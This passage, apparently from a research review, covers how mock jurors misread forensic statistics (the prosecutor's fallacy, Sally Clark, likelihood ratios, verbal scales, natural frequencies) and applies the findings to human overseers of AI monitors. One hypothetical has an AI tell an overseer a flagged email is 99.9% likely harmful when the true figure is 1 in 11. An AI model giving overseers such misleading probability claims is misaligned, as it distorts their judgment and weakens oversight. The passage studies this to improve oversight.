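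Two of the statements inverted the expert's probability. For the weaker DNA match, one was that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from Kelly than from a random person, and the other was that there was only one chance in 100 that it came from anyone else. Both concern the source of the DNA. The prosecutor's fallacy goes further and draws a conclusion about guilt, but it involves the same inversion.

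Just over half of the participants accepted each statement. Many of them had begun with a very low estimate of guilt, with a median of 1 in 1,000 among those who used a scale of chances. If someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Kelly is the source, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it to only about 9%. The chance that the DNA came from someone else would then be about 91%, compared with the 1% in the second statement.

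How often people accepted the statements depended on how the expert had expressed the evidence. Bali and colleagues (2021) gave members of the public a different written statement of the fallacy, and the table also includes their results, as reported by Morrison and colleagues.

| What the expert had given | "100 times more likely" | "One chance in 100" | Bali and colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
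| Likelihood ratio | 91% | 62% | 93% |
| Random-match probability | 57% | 75% | 74% |
| Verbal scale | 18% | 16% | 84% |

The first two columns suggest that people accept a sentence when it sounds like the testimony. An expert who gives a likelihood ratio says the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from Kelly. The fallacious sentence says it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from Kelly. A reader can easily miss the difference, and Thompson and Newman found that participants accepted each false statement most often when their expert had used similar words. A phrase such as "moderate support" resembles neither statement, and few participants who had read such a phrase accepted the false statements.

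Morrison and colleagues conclude that the high rates may be an artefact of the task, since participants may have agreed with a familiar-sounding sentence without noticing that its meaning had changed. Another of Thompson and Newman's results fits this explanation, because some participants accepted two views that are hard to hold together after thinking them through. About 28% agreed with at least one of the two inverted statements and also with a statement that the match had little value because many others could have left the trace.

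But superficial similarity cannot easily explain the 84% in Bali and colleagues' verbal group, whose testimony contained no number to invert. Thompson and Newman also screened out people who answered at random and required everyone to answer factual questions about the case correctly before continuing. Participants who accepted an inverted statement but not the defense attorney's fallacy voted to convict more often (32%) than those who accepted neither (15%). The error may have led some people to convict, or people who already thought Kelly guilty may have been readier to agree with a sentence that incriminated him.

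Researchers also sometimes score sensible answers as mistakes. Van Straalen and colleagues (2020, 2023) asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that a fingermark belonged to the suspect, and treated "yes" as the prosecutor's fallacy. When the likelihood ratio was 5 million, 40% to 42% of participants said yes. As Morrison and colleagues point out, these participants could have reached that answer correctly by combining the ratio with their own prior odds.

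The two sets of figures therefore measure different things. An estimate reveals the fallacy only if someone does a particular subtraction and reports the exact result. The acceptance task tests whether someone notices an error in a finished sentence, and a person can miss the error without having relied on it. The two measures differed widely in Thompson and Newman's study, where about half the participants accepted each inverted statement, but the median participant who answered in odds raised the odds of guilt by a factor of only 1.5.

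Relatively few people seem to produce the prosecutor's fallacy unaided, but many seem to accept it when someone else states it in plausible language. In Thompson and Schumann's second experiment, however, fewer than a third of students endorsed an explicit argument for the fallacy.

### The conviction of Sally Clark

Jurors in a real trial may hear both a statistic and a conclusion drawn from it. In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. Most of the evidence was medical, but the prosecution also asked an expert witness, Professor Roy Meadow, about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which doctors can't find the cause of a baby's sudden death.

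The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) sets out what Meadow told the jury. A large British study had put the chance of a SIDS death at 1 in 8,543 for a family with none of three risk factors, such as a smoker in the household. Meadow squared this figure to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths in one family. He said this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years, and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years in a row.

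Squaring the figure is valid only if one death in a family does not affect the chance of another. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that no one had given evidence for this. It also saw strong reasons to doubt it, since unknown genetic or environmental factors may make SIDS more likely in some families. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 100, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. The study included a warning that its figures did not account for other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only a table from it. Professor Berry, one of the study's editors, did tell the jury that squaring the figure was an oversimplification.

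Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. The Royal Statistical Society noted that some newspapers had reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Two murders in one family are also very rare, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were. A teaching page, CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian*, cites a rough estimate by Professor Ray Hill that when a family has lost two babies, SIDS is about ten times more likely than murder. If those were the only two possibilities, the chance of murder before the jury considered the medical evidence would be about 9%, far from the near-certain guilt that the newspapers' misreading implied.

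Meadow's words could have encouraged the confusion. He described 1 in 73 million as "the chance of the children dying naturally in these circumstances". A listener could take that as the chance that two babies would die naturally, or as the chance that these two deaths were natural. The judge told the jurors that courts do not convict on statistics. At Clark's first appeal, in 2000, the court cleared Meadow of misusing the figure but agreed that it was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural. It dismissed the appeal because it thought the rest of the case was overwhelming.

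Clark's second appeal succeeded in 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory tests that found bacteria in Harry's cerebrospinal fluid, which suggested that he might have died of an infection. The Court of Appeal said that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for overturning the convictions if the lawyers had argued the point fully. It suspected that the comparison with the Grand National had a major effect on the jury, but accepted that no one would ever know. The case is therefore good evidence that courts can let juries hear a misleading figure, but it does not show how many jurors committed the fallacy.

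The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) cites other English convictions that were successfully appealed in 1993 and 1996 because the prosecutor's fallacy had been committed at trial.

### When an AI states the conclusion

Suppose a company's AI monitor checks 20,000 emails a day, of which 2 are harmful. It flags both, along with 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 20. An AI system reports to an overseer: "The monitor flagged this email. It flags only 0.1% of harmless emails, so there is a 99.9% chance that this one is harmful." The true chance is 2 in 22, or 1 in 11.

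The overseer only has to decide whether the AI's conclusion is sound. That is closer to marking a sentence as correct than to estimating a probability, so the high acceptance rates may be a better guide than the 2% to 17%. The lower rates would be more relevant if the AI gave only the false-positive rate and the overseer had to estimate the probability. Both predictions are inferences from forensic cases. The blogger who tested Pangram on old books misread its false-positive rate in this way, so people can make the mistake with AI outputs, but one example doesn't show how often they do.

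Overseers may do better than the mock jurors. Thompson and Newman asked the jurors whether a sentence correctly interpreted someone's testimony, and their answers had no consequences. An overseer who is about to discipline an employee has more reason to check. Experience with this kind of evidence may also help. The professionals in Taroni and Aitken's study made far fewer mistakes than the students, though they still accepted the fallacy 15% of the time.

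Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, so asking overseers whether they understood an argument may not identify those who need help. The effect of similar wording is also a concern, because an AI system that writes both the statistic and the conclusion will often phrase them alike. Researchers could test this by giving some overseers the flag and its error rate, and others the same information with the false conclusion attached. If the forensic results carry over, the second group should make the mistake more often, especially when the conclusion repeats the wording of the statistic.

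An overseer could also make the defense attorney's mistake and ignore the flag because the monitor flags 20 harmless emails every day. But the flag has raised the chance that this email is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, and checking all 22 flagged emails would uncover both harmful ones.

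## How much weight people give to strong and weak evidence

Most mock jurors who give their own estimates of guilt raise them after a match, but by much less than Bayes' rule requires. This is the opposite of the prosecutor's fallacy, which makes a match seem far more incriminating than it is when the prior probability is low.

Morrison and colleagues found this pattern in all but one of the nine papers that tested for it. When an expert presented a likelihood ratio of one million, the median participant often updated as if it were below 10. It made little difference whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability or a phrase such as "strong support".

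People also give too little weight to smaller likelihood ratios. Nance and Morris (2002) presented a ratio of 25, and the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9. A ratio of 25 should move someone from 20% to 86%, but an effective ratio of 4.5 would move them only to 53%. In a later study, Nance and Morris (2005) presented a ratio at least 160 times larger, and the median effective ratio was only 7.

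People varied widely around these medians. Most participants in Thompson and Newman who answered in odds had effective likelihood ratios between 1 and 10, but the full range was 0.01 to 10,000. Very few people follow Bayes' rule exactly. Only 9 of the 504 participants in Thompson and colleagues (2025) clearly did.

Bayer and colleagues (2016) may be the exception. When participants saw a likelihood ratio beside a full list of verbal equivalents, the median effective value had the right order of magnitude. However, participants chose their prior from a list of eight options and their posterior from a different list of five, and Morrison and colleagues could not tell how the researchers had converted those answers into ratios.

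### A single step or a smooth curve

Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort likelihood ratios into two groups, low and high, with the dividing line somewhere between 100 and 450. People would make a small adjustment for any low value and a larger one for any high value, and hardly distinguish between values in the same group.

The idea that people give similar weight to all high likelihood ratios comes mainly from studies that tested more than two ratios or only high ones. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 students and online recruits a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert linked the defendant's shoe to a mark. Participants gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), participants' average probability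 estimate was about the same for ratios of 5 and 55. It was higher for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same for all three. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) found no difference between 5,500 and 5.5 million.

If the hypothesis is right, many researchers have overestimated how well people distinguish strong from weak evidence. A typical study compares two values, such as 100 and one million, that fall on opposite sides of the proposed step. Participants could distinguish those two values while treating 1,000 and one million as the same.

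Morrison and colleagues devised the hypothesis to explain results they had already seen. It is untested, and they recommend an experiment with at least two values on each side of the step. Some existing results don't fit it well. Koehler (1996) found no difference between values of 100 and 1,000. When Thompson and Newman's participants answered in odds, they gave a shoeprint with a likelihood ratio of one million no more weight than one with a ratio of 100.

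People can also tell large numbers apart when they compare them directly. Thompson and colleagues (2018) asked people which of two random-match probabilities was stronger evidence, and only 18% wrongly chose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 million. Thompson's slides, *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence*, report scores for how strong people thought various statements about a fingerprint were. A print that one person in 100,000 would share scored 74%, one shared by 1 in 1,000 scored 51%, and one shared by 1 in 10 scored 20%. Both of the rarer prints lie above the proposed step. Mock jurors may therefore understand that one large number is stronger evidence than another, but not know how much more it should change their judgment.

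A smooth curve could produce some of the same results as a step. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested 500 people with a card game. A computer picked one of two decks with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. If diamonds made up 90% of one deck and 10% of the other, a diamond had a likelihood ratio of 9.

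The researchers measured the strength of a card, S, as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. They found that people treated it as if its strength were:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength. On this curve, people treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were about 5, so they give a probability of 83% when the correct answer is 90%. But they give too much weight to very weak evidence, meaning cards with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8, and treat the weakest cards as roughly twice as strong as they are.

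The strongest card in the game had a likelihood ratio of about 20, so the experiment cannot show whether there is a step between 100 and 450. People did respond gradually to differences among low values, which the single-step hypothesis doesn't predict. If the curve continued to a likelihood ratio of one million, people would treat that ratio as about 650. But mock jurors' effective values are often below 10, so something else must also be lowering them.

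Higher stakes do not seem to remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues found signs of it in sports betting and stock options, where people risk their own money. They could not directly measure how strong the news was in those markets, so they assumed that news is usually weaker when the outcome is further away.

### Other explanations for the small changes

Part of the shortfall arises because people answer in whole percentages, which are too coarse to register the largest likelihood ratios. But this can't explain the results for lower ratios. Bali and colleagues (2021) presented a likelihood ratio of 100, which a whole-percentage scale can register for anyone who starts at 50% or below, and the median effective ratio was still under 10.

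Removing the upper limit does not solve the problem either. Half of Thompson and Newman's participants could write any number to state how many times more likely the suspect was to be guilty than not guilty, or the reverse. Their median effective likelihood ratio was 1.5. The other half chose from 17 options, from "impossible" to "certain", with each step changing the odds by a factor of about ten. Their answers moved up by an average of two steps for DNA and one for a shoeprint, equivalent to likelihood ratios of about 100 and 10.

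Thompson and Newman think the list measures belief more accurately, because people find it easier to tick an extreme answer than to invent one. Most of those who answered in odds wrote numbers with only one or two digits. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people chose a position on the list without paying much attention to the numbers. Researchers could test this by changing the numbers beside the 17 options. If people ticked the same positions, the list would be a poor measure of belief. Even on the list, participants treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of one million as if the ratio were about 100.

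Another explanation is that many researchers asked about guilt when the expert's number concerned only the source of the trace. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 5% chance that an innocent suspect's shoe left the print on an earlier, harmless visit. The probability of a match if the suspect is innocent is then at least 5%, so the likelihood ratio for guilt cannot exceed 20, however rare the shoe is. If the expert reported a likelihood ratio of one million, a juror who used 20 instead would be reasoning correctly.

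Thompson and colleagues (2025) avoided both of these problems. They showed participants a video of testimony about a voice recording and let them give any odds that the speaker was the suspect. Most participants still gave the evidence less weight than its likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 warranted. The result is not quite decisive, because participants chose a range from a short list before writing their own number, and the list may have influenced them.

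Participants may also have doubted that the method could be so precise. Thompson and Newman found that people gave DNA more weight than a shoeprint even when the expert gave the same number for both. When the expert said that one person in 100 would match the DNA, participants on average put the chance of a coincidental match at just below 1 in 1,000. For shoeprints, they thought a coincidental match was more likely than the expert had said.

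Discounting a match for possible error can be rational, so Thompson and Newman asked each participant how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence was, and calculated how much weight the match deserved given those answers. People who used the list of options gave DNA a weight that was not significantly different from the calculated value, but they gave shoeprints about one-thirtieth of the weight their own estimates of error implied. Among people who answered in odds, the median calculated likelihood ratio was 98, compared with the 1.5 they actually used.

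Doubt can therefore explain much of the gap between one million and 100, but not all of the under-weighting. For DNA, the conclusion depends on which way of answering is more accurate. There is good evidence that people under-weight strong statistics, but a median below 10 for a ratio of one million probably understates how much they believe them.

### Verbal scales

Some forensic scientists replace the number with a phrase from a verbal scale, a fixed list in which each phrase stands for a range of likelihood ratios. The Association of Forensic Science Providers, a body for laboratories in the United Kingdom and Ireland, published this one in 2009:

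| Likelihood ratio | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support |

An expert who follows such a scale works out the likelihood ratio first and then looks up the matching phrase. When there isn't enough data to calculate the ratio, the expert may estimate it from experience, and a phrase can then seem more honest than a precise figure.

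The phrases lose information, because "very strong support" covers likelihood ratios of both 10,000 and 900,000, and a juror who hears only the phrase cannot tell which was found. Other scales use different phrases and ranges, and Morrison and colleagues describe the boundaries as arbitrary. They also object that "strong support for the theory that the shoe made the mark" leaves out how probable the evidence would be if another shoe had made it. A phrase such as "much more probable if this shoe made the mark than if another did" would keep that comparison, but none of the papers they reviewed tested one.

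People tend to rank the phrases in the right order. In Thompson's slides, "extremely strong support" scored 74%, "moderate support" 36% and "weak support" 13%. "Extremely strong support" scored the same as a fingerprint that one person in 100,000 would share, although on the scale above it means a likelihood ratio of more than one million. A larger problem is at the bottom of the scale, where people may misread the direction of the evidence as well as its strength.

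### When weak support counts against a conclusion

In Martire and colleagues' larceny study, some participants read that the shoe evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution. On average, they became less confident that the defendant was guilty, which is called the weak-evidence effect. According to Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the expert gave other participants the corresponding number, telling them that the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made the mark than if it had not. They became slightly more confident of guilt, which is the right direction.

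Martire and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 411 people, in which the expert evidence favoured either the prosecution or the defence. The effect appeared again when weak evidence favoured the prosecution, mostly with the verbal phrase, but not when weak evidence favoured the defence.

In 2014 the same group compared four ways of presenting the evidence, using 404 participants and a short account of a burglary trial. Morrison and colleagues report how often participants showed the effect:

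| What participants saw | Share showing the weak-evidence effect |
|---|---|
| A verbal phrase alone | 64% |
| A cross marking the strength of the evidence on a line | 38% |
| A verbal phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Showing the whole scale halved the error. A reader who sees that "weak or limited" stands for a likelihood ratio above 1 can work out that the evidence points towards guilt. A number such as 4.5 is more direct, but 13% of participants still got it wrong, some perhaps because they weren't paying attention. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, where the weakest evidence had a likelihood ratio of 100, about 7% of participants also lowered their estimate of guilt after learning of the match.

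Martire and colleagues think the effect occurs because jurors expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, so when the evidence is weak, they infer that the case is poor. If jurors expect less from the defence, this would also explain why weak defence evidence did not have the same effect.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested a similar idea with a game. Five hidden sticks were each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wanted to convince a judge that the sticks' average length was above 5 inches, and the other that it was below. Each contestant could see all the sticks and reveal one. The 723 participants first predicted which sticks the contestants would show, and then played the judge.

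Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. Taken alone, this is weak evidence for a high average. But if that contestant always shows the longest stick available, none of the others is longer than 6 inches. If all lengths are equally likely to begin with, the average is then probably about 4 inches, so the judge should lean towards "shorter".

About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, these participants gave an average answer of 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The other third, who did not expect this, averaged 50. This result is what Barnett and colleagues' theory predicted, but they did not assign the expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

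The weak-evidence effect is therefore sometimes a reasonable response to a persuader. It is a mistake when the source reports whatever it finds, as a forensic scientist is supposed to do. If an AI system has searched all of an employee's records for signs of fraud and presents only one slight anomaly, its overseer can reasonably suspect that there was no stronger evidence to find. But if a monitor automatically reports every anomaly, a slight one should still raise the overseer's suspicion a little. An overseer who does not know how the AI selected its evidence cannot tell which response is right.

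### What under-weighting would do to an overseer

In the expense-account example, a suspicious pattern has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 2,000 to about one third. A manager who treated the ratio as 10 would put the chance at about 0.5% and might not look at the account again. A manager who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would put it at 99.9%. Under-weighting makes the estimate too low and the prosecutor's fallacy makes it too high, so a warning against one could make the other worse. Telling managers to be sceptical of impressive statistics would help those who jump to 99.9%, but could lead those who already give the pattern too little weight to give it even less.

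A manager's final estimate also depends on their starting estimate. If a manager wrongly thinks that one employee in five commits fraud, and then gives the pattern an effective likelihood ratio of 10, they would estimate a 71% chance of fraud. That is too high even though the manager under-weighted the evidence. To find out why an overseer is wrong, researchers would need to ask them for an estimate both before and after the AI presents its argument.

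If overseers respond in a single step, they will also miss important differences between strong pieces of evidence. A pattern with a likelihood ratio of one million would raise the chance of fraud to 99.8%, which might justify suspending an employee. A ratio of 1,000 would raise it only to one third, which justifies no more than an audit. An AI system could help by giving the resulting probability, if the base rate it uses is sound.

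Misreading weak evidence does the most harm when there is a lot of it. One sign of fraud with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise the chance of fraud from 0.05% to only 0.2%, so misreading it would matter little. But four independent signs of the same strength have a combined ratio of about 410, which would raise the chance to 17%. A manager who read each report of "limited support" as a point in the employee's favour would become more confident of the employee's innocence with each report.

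When Augenblick and colleagues showed players of the card game three cards at once, the players paid too little attention to the number of cards. When players could pay to see cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. An overseer who chooses which checks to run on an AI's work might likewise run too many uninformative tests. But people who had played more rounds made smaller errors, so practice may help.

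These predictions all assume that overseers treat an AI's numbers as mock jurors treat an expert's. Overseers might trust a well-known AI system as they trust DNA evidence, or discount an unfamiliar monitor as they discount shoeprint evidence.

### How people read an AI's confidence

A language model's answer can also come with a confidence level, either in words or as a percentage. This is already the probability that the answer is correct, like a forecast, so the research on under-weighted likelihood ratios does not apply directly. The research on verbal scales is more relevant, because people still have to decide how much confidence a phrase expresses.

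In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that answers from three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, were correct. Each participant read 40 questions, most of them too hard for someone without specialist knowledge, along with the model's answer and usually an explanation. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Participants did not see this confidence.

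The study measured how well the models' internal confidence, and people's confidence in the models' answers, separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Mock jurors, by contrast, usually give a match too little weight, so it would be wrong to assume that overseers will under-weight everything an AI tells them.

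In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence in the answers rose in that order. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As with forensic verbal scales, ranking the phrases correctly shows only modest understanding, and in this experiment the phrases were initially unrelated to the models' actual confidence.

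Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases did match the models' internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which a model had said "not sure" when its confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium and "sure" when it was high. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across those experiments they had chosen the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the AI (33% compared with 39%). Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a non-expert which answer is right, but it could still help an overseer who can reject the answer or send it to a specialist.

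Everyday words for probability are even less precise than a forensic verbal scale. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. An overseer might therefore read "possible fraud" as more probable than "possible typing error" because fraud is more serious, or as less probable because fraud is rarer.

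Other words vary less in meaning but are still imprecise. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier studies as a human benchmark for language models. In one of these studies, the average meaning of "likely" was 72%, and in another the middle half of answers ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", have consistent enough meanings to form a standard scale. It also cites evidence that language models translate such words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' prior beliefs about a statement distort the result. So an AI's "likely" might mean different things on different subjects.

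Percentages avoid this ambiguity, and models can learn to give them. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to give a number reflected their own confidence slightly better than models trained to use words. The experiment did not test readers, so it does not show whether people make better decisions with a percentage.

Even an overseer who understood every confidence statement perfectly might not be able to tell which answers are wrong, because a model's confidence can match its overall error rate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model's confidence is accurate on average and 25% of its answers are wrong. Lowering the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would mean discarding more than half of the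 correct ones, and the overseer would receive fewer than 40 of every 100 answers.

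## Presentation formats: frequencies, imagined examples, ratios and records of past accuracy

An expert can truthfully describe the strength of a match in several ways, and mock jurors react to them differently. The table shows one match in six formats. In this example, a suspect's blood matches a stain, 1 person in 1,000 would match, and 500,000 people live in the city.

| Format | What the jury hears |
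|---|---|
| Single-case probability | If someone else left the blood, there is a 0.1% chance that the suspect would match |
| Population frequency | One in every 1,000 people in the city would match |
| Natural frequencies | Of the 500,000 people in the city, one left the blood and would match. About 500 others would match too |
| Likelihood ratio | The match is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect left the blood than if someone else did |
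| Conversion chart | If you thought there was a 1% chance that he left the blood, you should now think 91%. If you thought 10%, you should now think 99% |
| Record of past accuracy | In tests, the laboratory correctly reported a match for all 1,000 pairs of samples from the same person, and wrongly for 1 of 1,000 pairs from different people |

Natural frequencies are counts from a single population that include the base rate, here one true source among 500,000 people. The single-case probability, the population frequency and the likelihood ratio all omit the base rate, and readers using a conversion chart must supply their own. The laboratory's record shows how often it makes mistakes, not how rare the blood is, but these figures also give a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

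### Wording that brings other people to mind

Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, describes a hearing before O. J. Simpson's murder trial. A police expert testified that about 1 in 200 people had the blood characteristics found in drops leading away from the scene. Under cross-examination he agreed that about 40,000 people in Los Angeles County had them. Koehler calculates a starker contrast for DNA. If one person in a billion has a certain profile, a randomly chosen stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing it, but there is a 99.6% chance that somebody else on Earth does, assuming a population of 5.5 billion. A prosecutor could accurately quote the first figure, and a defence lawyer could accurately quote the second.

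In experiments published in 2001, Koehler tested how much the wording of a match statistic affects mock jurors. Some read that there was a 0.1% probability that the suspect would match if he was not the source. Others read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match. According to a Newswise press release, *Conviction or Acquittal*, Koehler made the same comparison for a match probability of one in a billion. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of the jurors who saw probabilities thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of those who saw frequencies. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) reports that more than a third of those who read the Houston sentence were 99% sure that the suspect was not the source.

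Either answer could be correct, depending on the juror's starting estimate. A juror who began at 10% should finish at just over 99%, while one who began by suspecting all 500,000 residents of a city equally should finish at about 0.2%. But both groups judged the same case, so the wording probably caused most of the difference.

One sentence gives a percentage for the suspect and the other gives a frequency for other people, so they differ in both number format and whom the number describes. Koehler also tested the two mixed versions, one with a frequency for the suspect and one with a percentage of the people in Houston. Lindsey and colleagues report that conviction rates for these fell between those for the original two, which suggests that both features matter.

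Koehler and Macchi (2004) proposed that a match seems weaker when people can easily think of others who would match, an idea they called exemplar cuing. Readers can picture some of the people described by "one in 1,000 people in Houston" more easily than they can when given a 0.1% chance for one suspect. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) lists some of the wordings Koehler and Macchi used to study the idea. One version gave the rate as 0.1 in a hundred, and another as 2 in 2,000. A tenth of a person is hard to imagine, so if the theory is right, a match should seem stronger to jurors who read "0.1".

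The frequency wording helped with one task. Koehler asked how many people in a city of 500,000 would match, and 60.7% of those who had read a frequency gave the right answer (500), compared with 42.1% of those who had read a probability. But the defense attorney's fallacy also starts from a correct count. Most mock jurors already give a match too little weight, so wording that leads them to give it even less will often make their estimates of guilt less accurate. Koehler's results are better evidence that wording can shift people's judgments in one direction than that it can help them reason.

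Thompson and Schumann's experiment with the hair in the ski mask has the same limitation. In that experiment, students who read a percentage and a head count gave lower estimates of guilt.

### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies bring other people to mind, and they also do part of the calculation for the reader. *Communicating Statistical Information* (Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues, 2000) shows how to construct them, using the example of a screening test for colorectal cancer. About 0.3% of people have the disease. The test is positive for 50% of people who have it and 3% of people who do not.

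1. Choose a population, such as 10,000 people, and apply the base rate. Thirty people have cancer.
2. Apply the test's detection rate to those 30. Fifteen test positive.
3. Apply the false-positive rate to the other 9,970. About 300 test positive.
4. Compare the true positives with all the positives. Fifteen of the 315 people who test positive have cancer, or about 5%.

When physicians saw the percentages, 1 of 24 worked out the right answer. Of another 24 who saw the counts, 16 did.

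Lindsey and colleagues say that replacing percentages with frequencies does not improve people's reasoning if each frequency has its own denominator. For example, readers might be told that 3 in 1,000 people have cancer, that a test is positive for 50 in 100 people with cancer, and that it is positive for 3 in 100 healthy people. They would still have to combine these rates themselves.

The same researchers tested natural frequencies with 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany. Each person read two realistic rape case files, one giving the DNA statistics as probabilities and the other giving them as natural frequencies. In one case the victim had identified the defendant before the DNA test, and in the other the police had found the defendant through a DNA database.

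The probability version said that up to 10 million men fitted the description of the attacker, that 0.0001% of people had the DNA profile, and that 0.001% of people without it would wrongly appear to match. The frequency version said that 10 of the 10 million men had the profile, and that about 100 of the others would wrongly appear to match. From the counts, a reader can see that about 110 men would match and that one of them is the source. With no other evidence, the chance that a man who matches is the source is therefore 1 in 110, or 0.9%. (These figures come from the appendix to Lindsey and colleagues. Hoffrage and colleagues give a higher false-positive rate, 0.003, for the same experiment.)

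Hoffrage and colleagues report these results:

| Result | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who found the correct probability | 13% | 68% |
| Students who found the correct probability | Under 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

Low effort does not seem to explain the poor results with probabilities. Most people spent about two hours on the task, and paying some students extra for correct answers made no difference. With the probability version, 50% to 60% of answers came from subtracting the profile's frequency from 100%, and most of the rest repeated a number from the testimony. Half of the participants had seen the natural frequencies just before, but this did not help them with the probabilities.

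Kaye, who edited the journal that published Lindsey and colleagues' study, objected in the same issue that the experiment could not show whether writing the statistics as whole numbers would help on its own. The frequency group had received the numbers of true and false positives and only had to divide, while the probability group had to work out those numbers first. Lindsey and colleagues themselves say natural frequencies help because part of the calculation is "already done", which is a reason to use them in reports for jurors or overseers.

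A more serious problem, which Kaye also pointed out, is that the "correct" answer assumes all 10 million men were equally likely to be the source. This is reasonable if the DNA is the only evidence. But if the victim has identified the defendant, he was more likely than a random man to be the source even before the test, so the chance that he is the source is above 0.9%. A juror who just divided 1 by 110 would be ignoring the victim's identification. Verdicts in the two cases did not differ significantly, so some participants may have done this.

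The experiment also cannot fully separate better reasoning from a general push towards acquittal. Either would have reduced the number of guilty verdicts, because the DNA evidence alone left only a small chance that the defendant was the source. The calculations show that many people did reason better. To test whether this explains their verdicts, researchers would need to add a case in which the counts point strongly towards guilt, such as one where 99 of the 100 people who match are guilty. If better reasoning is the cause, natural frequencies should lead to more convictions in that case.

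### Likelihood ratios and conversion charts

A likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate, which suits a court where jurors are supposed to judge the rest of the case for themselves. But Koehler concluded from the mock-juror study in his 1996 article that likelihood ratios would probably confuse jurors. According to Kaye and colleagues' summary, some jurors read that one person in 100 or 1,000 would match, others read the equivalent likelihood ratio, and others read a version that wrongly turned the ratio into odds that the defendant was the source. The jurors reacted differently to the three versions, although the evidence was the same.

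In Thompson and Newman's experiment, match probabilities did better than likelihood ratios in one respect. Morrison and colleagues report that when participants answered in odds, they gave a very rare shoeprint more weight than a fairly common one if the expert had used match probabilities, but not if the expert had used likelihood ratios or verbal phrases. For DNA, they distinguished strong evidence from weaker evidence in all three formats.

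A conversion chart is meant to help people use a likelihood ratio without doing the arithmetic. Readers find the row for what they believed beforehand and read off what they should believe now. For a likelihood ratio of 25, some of the rows would be:

| Probability before the match | Probability after the match |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 75% | 99% |

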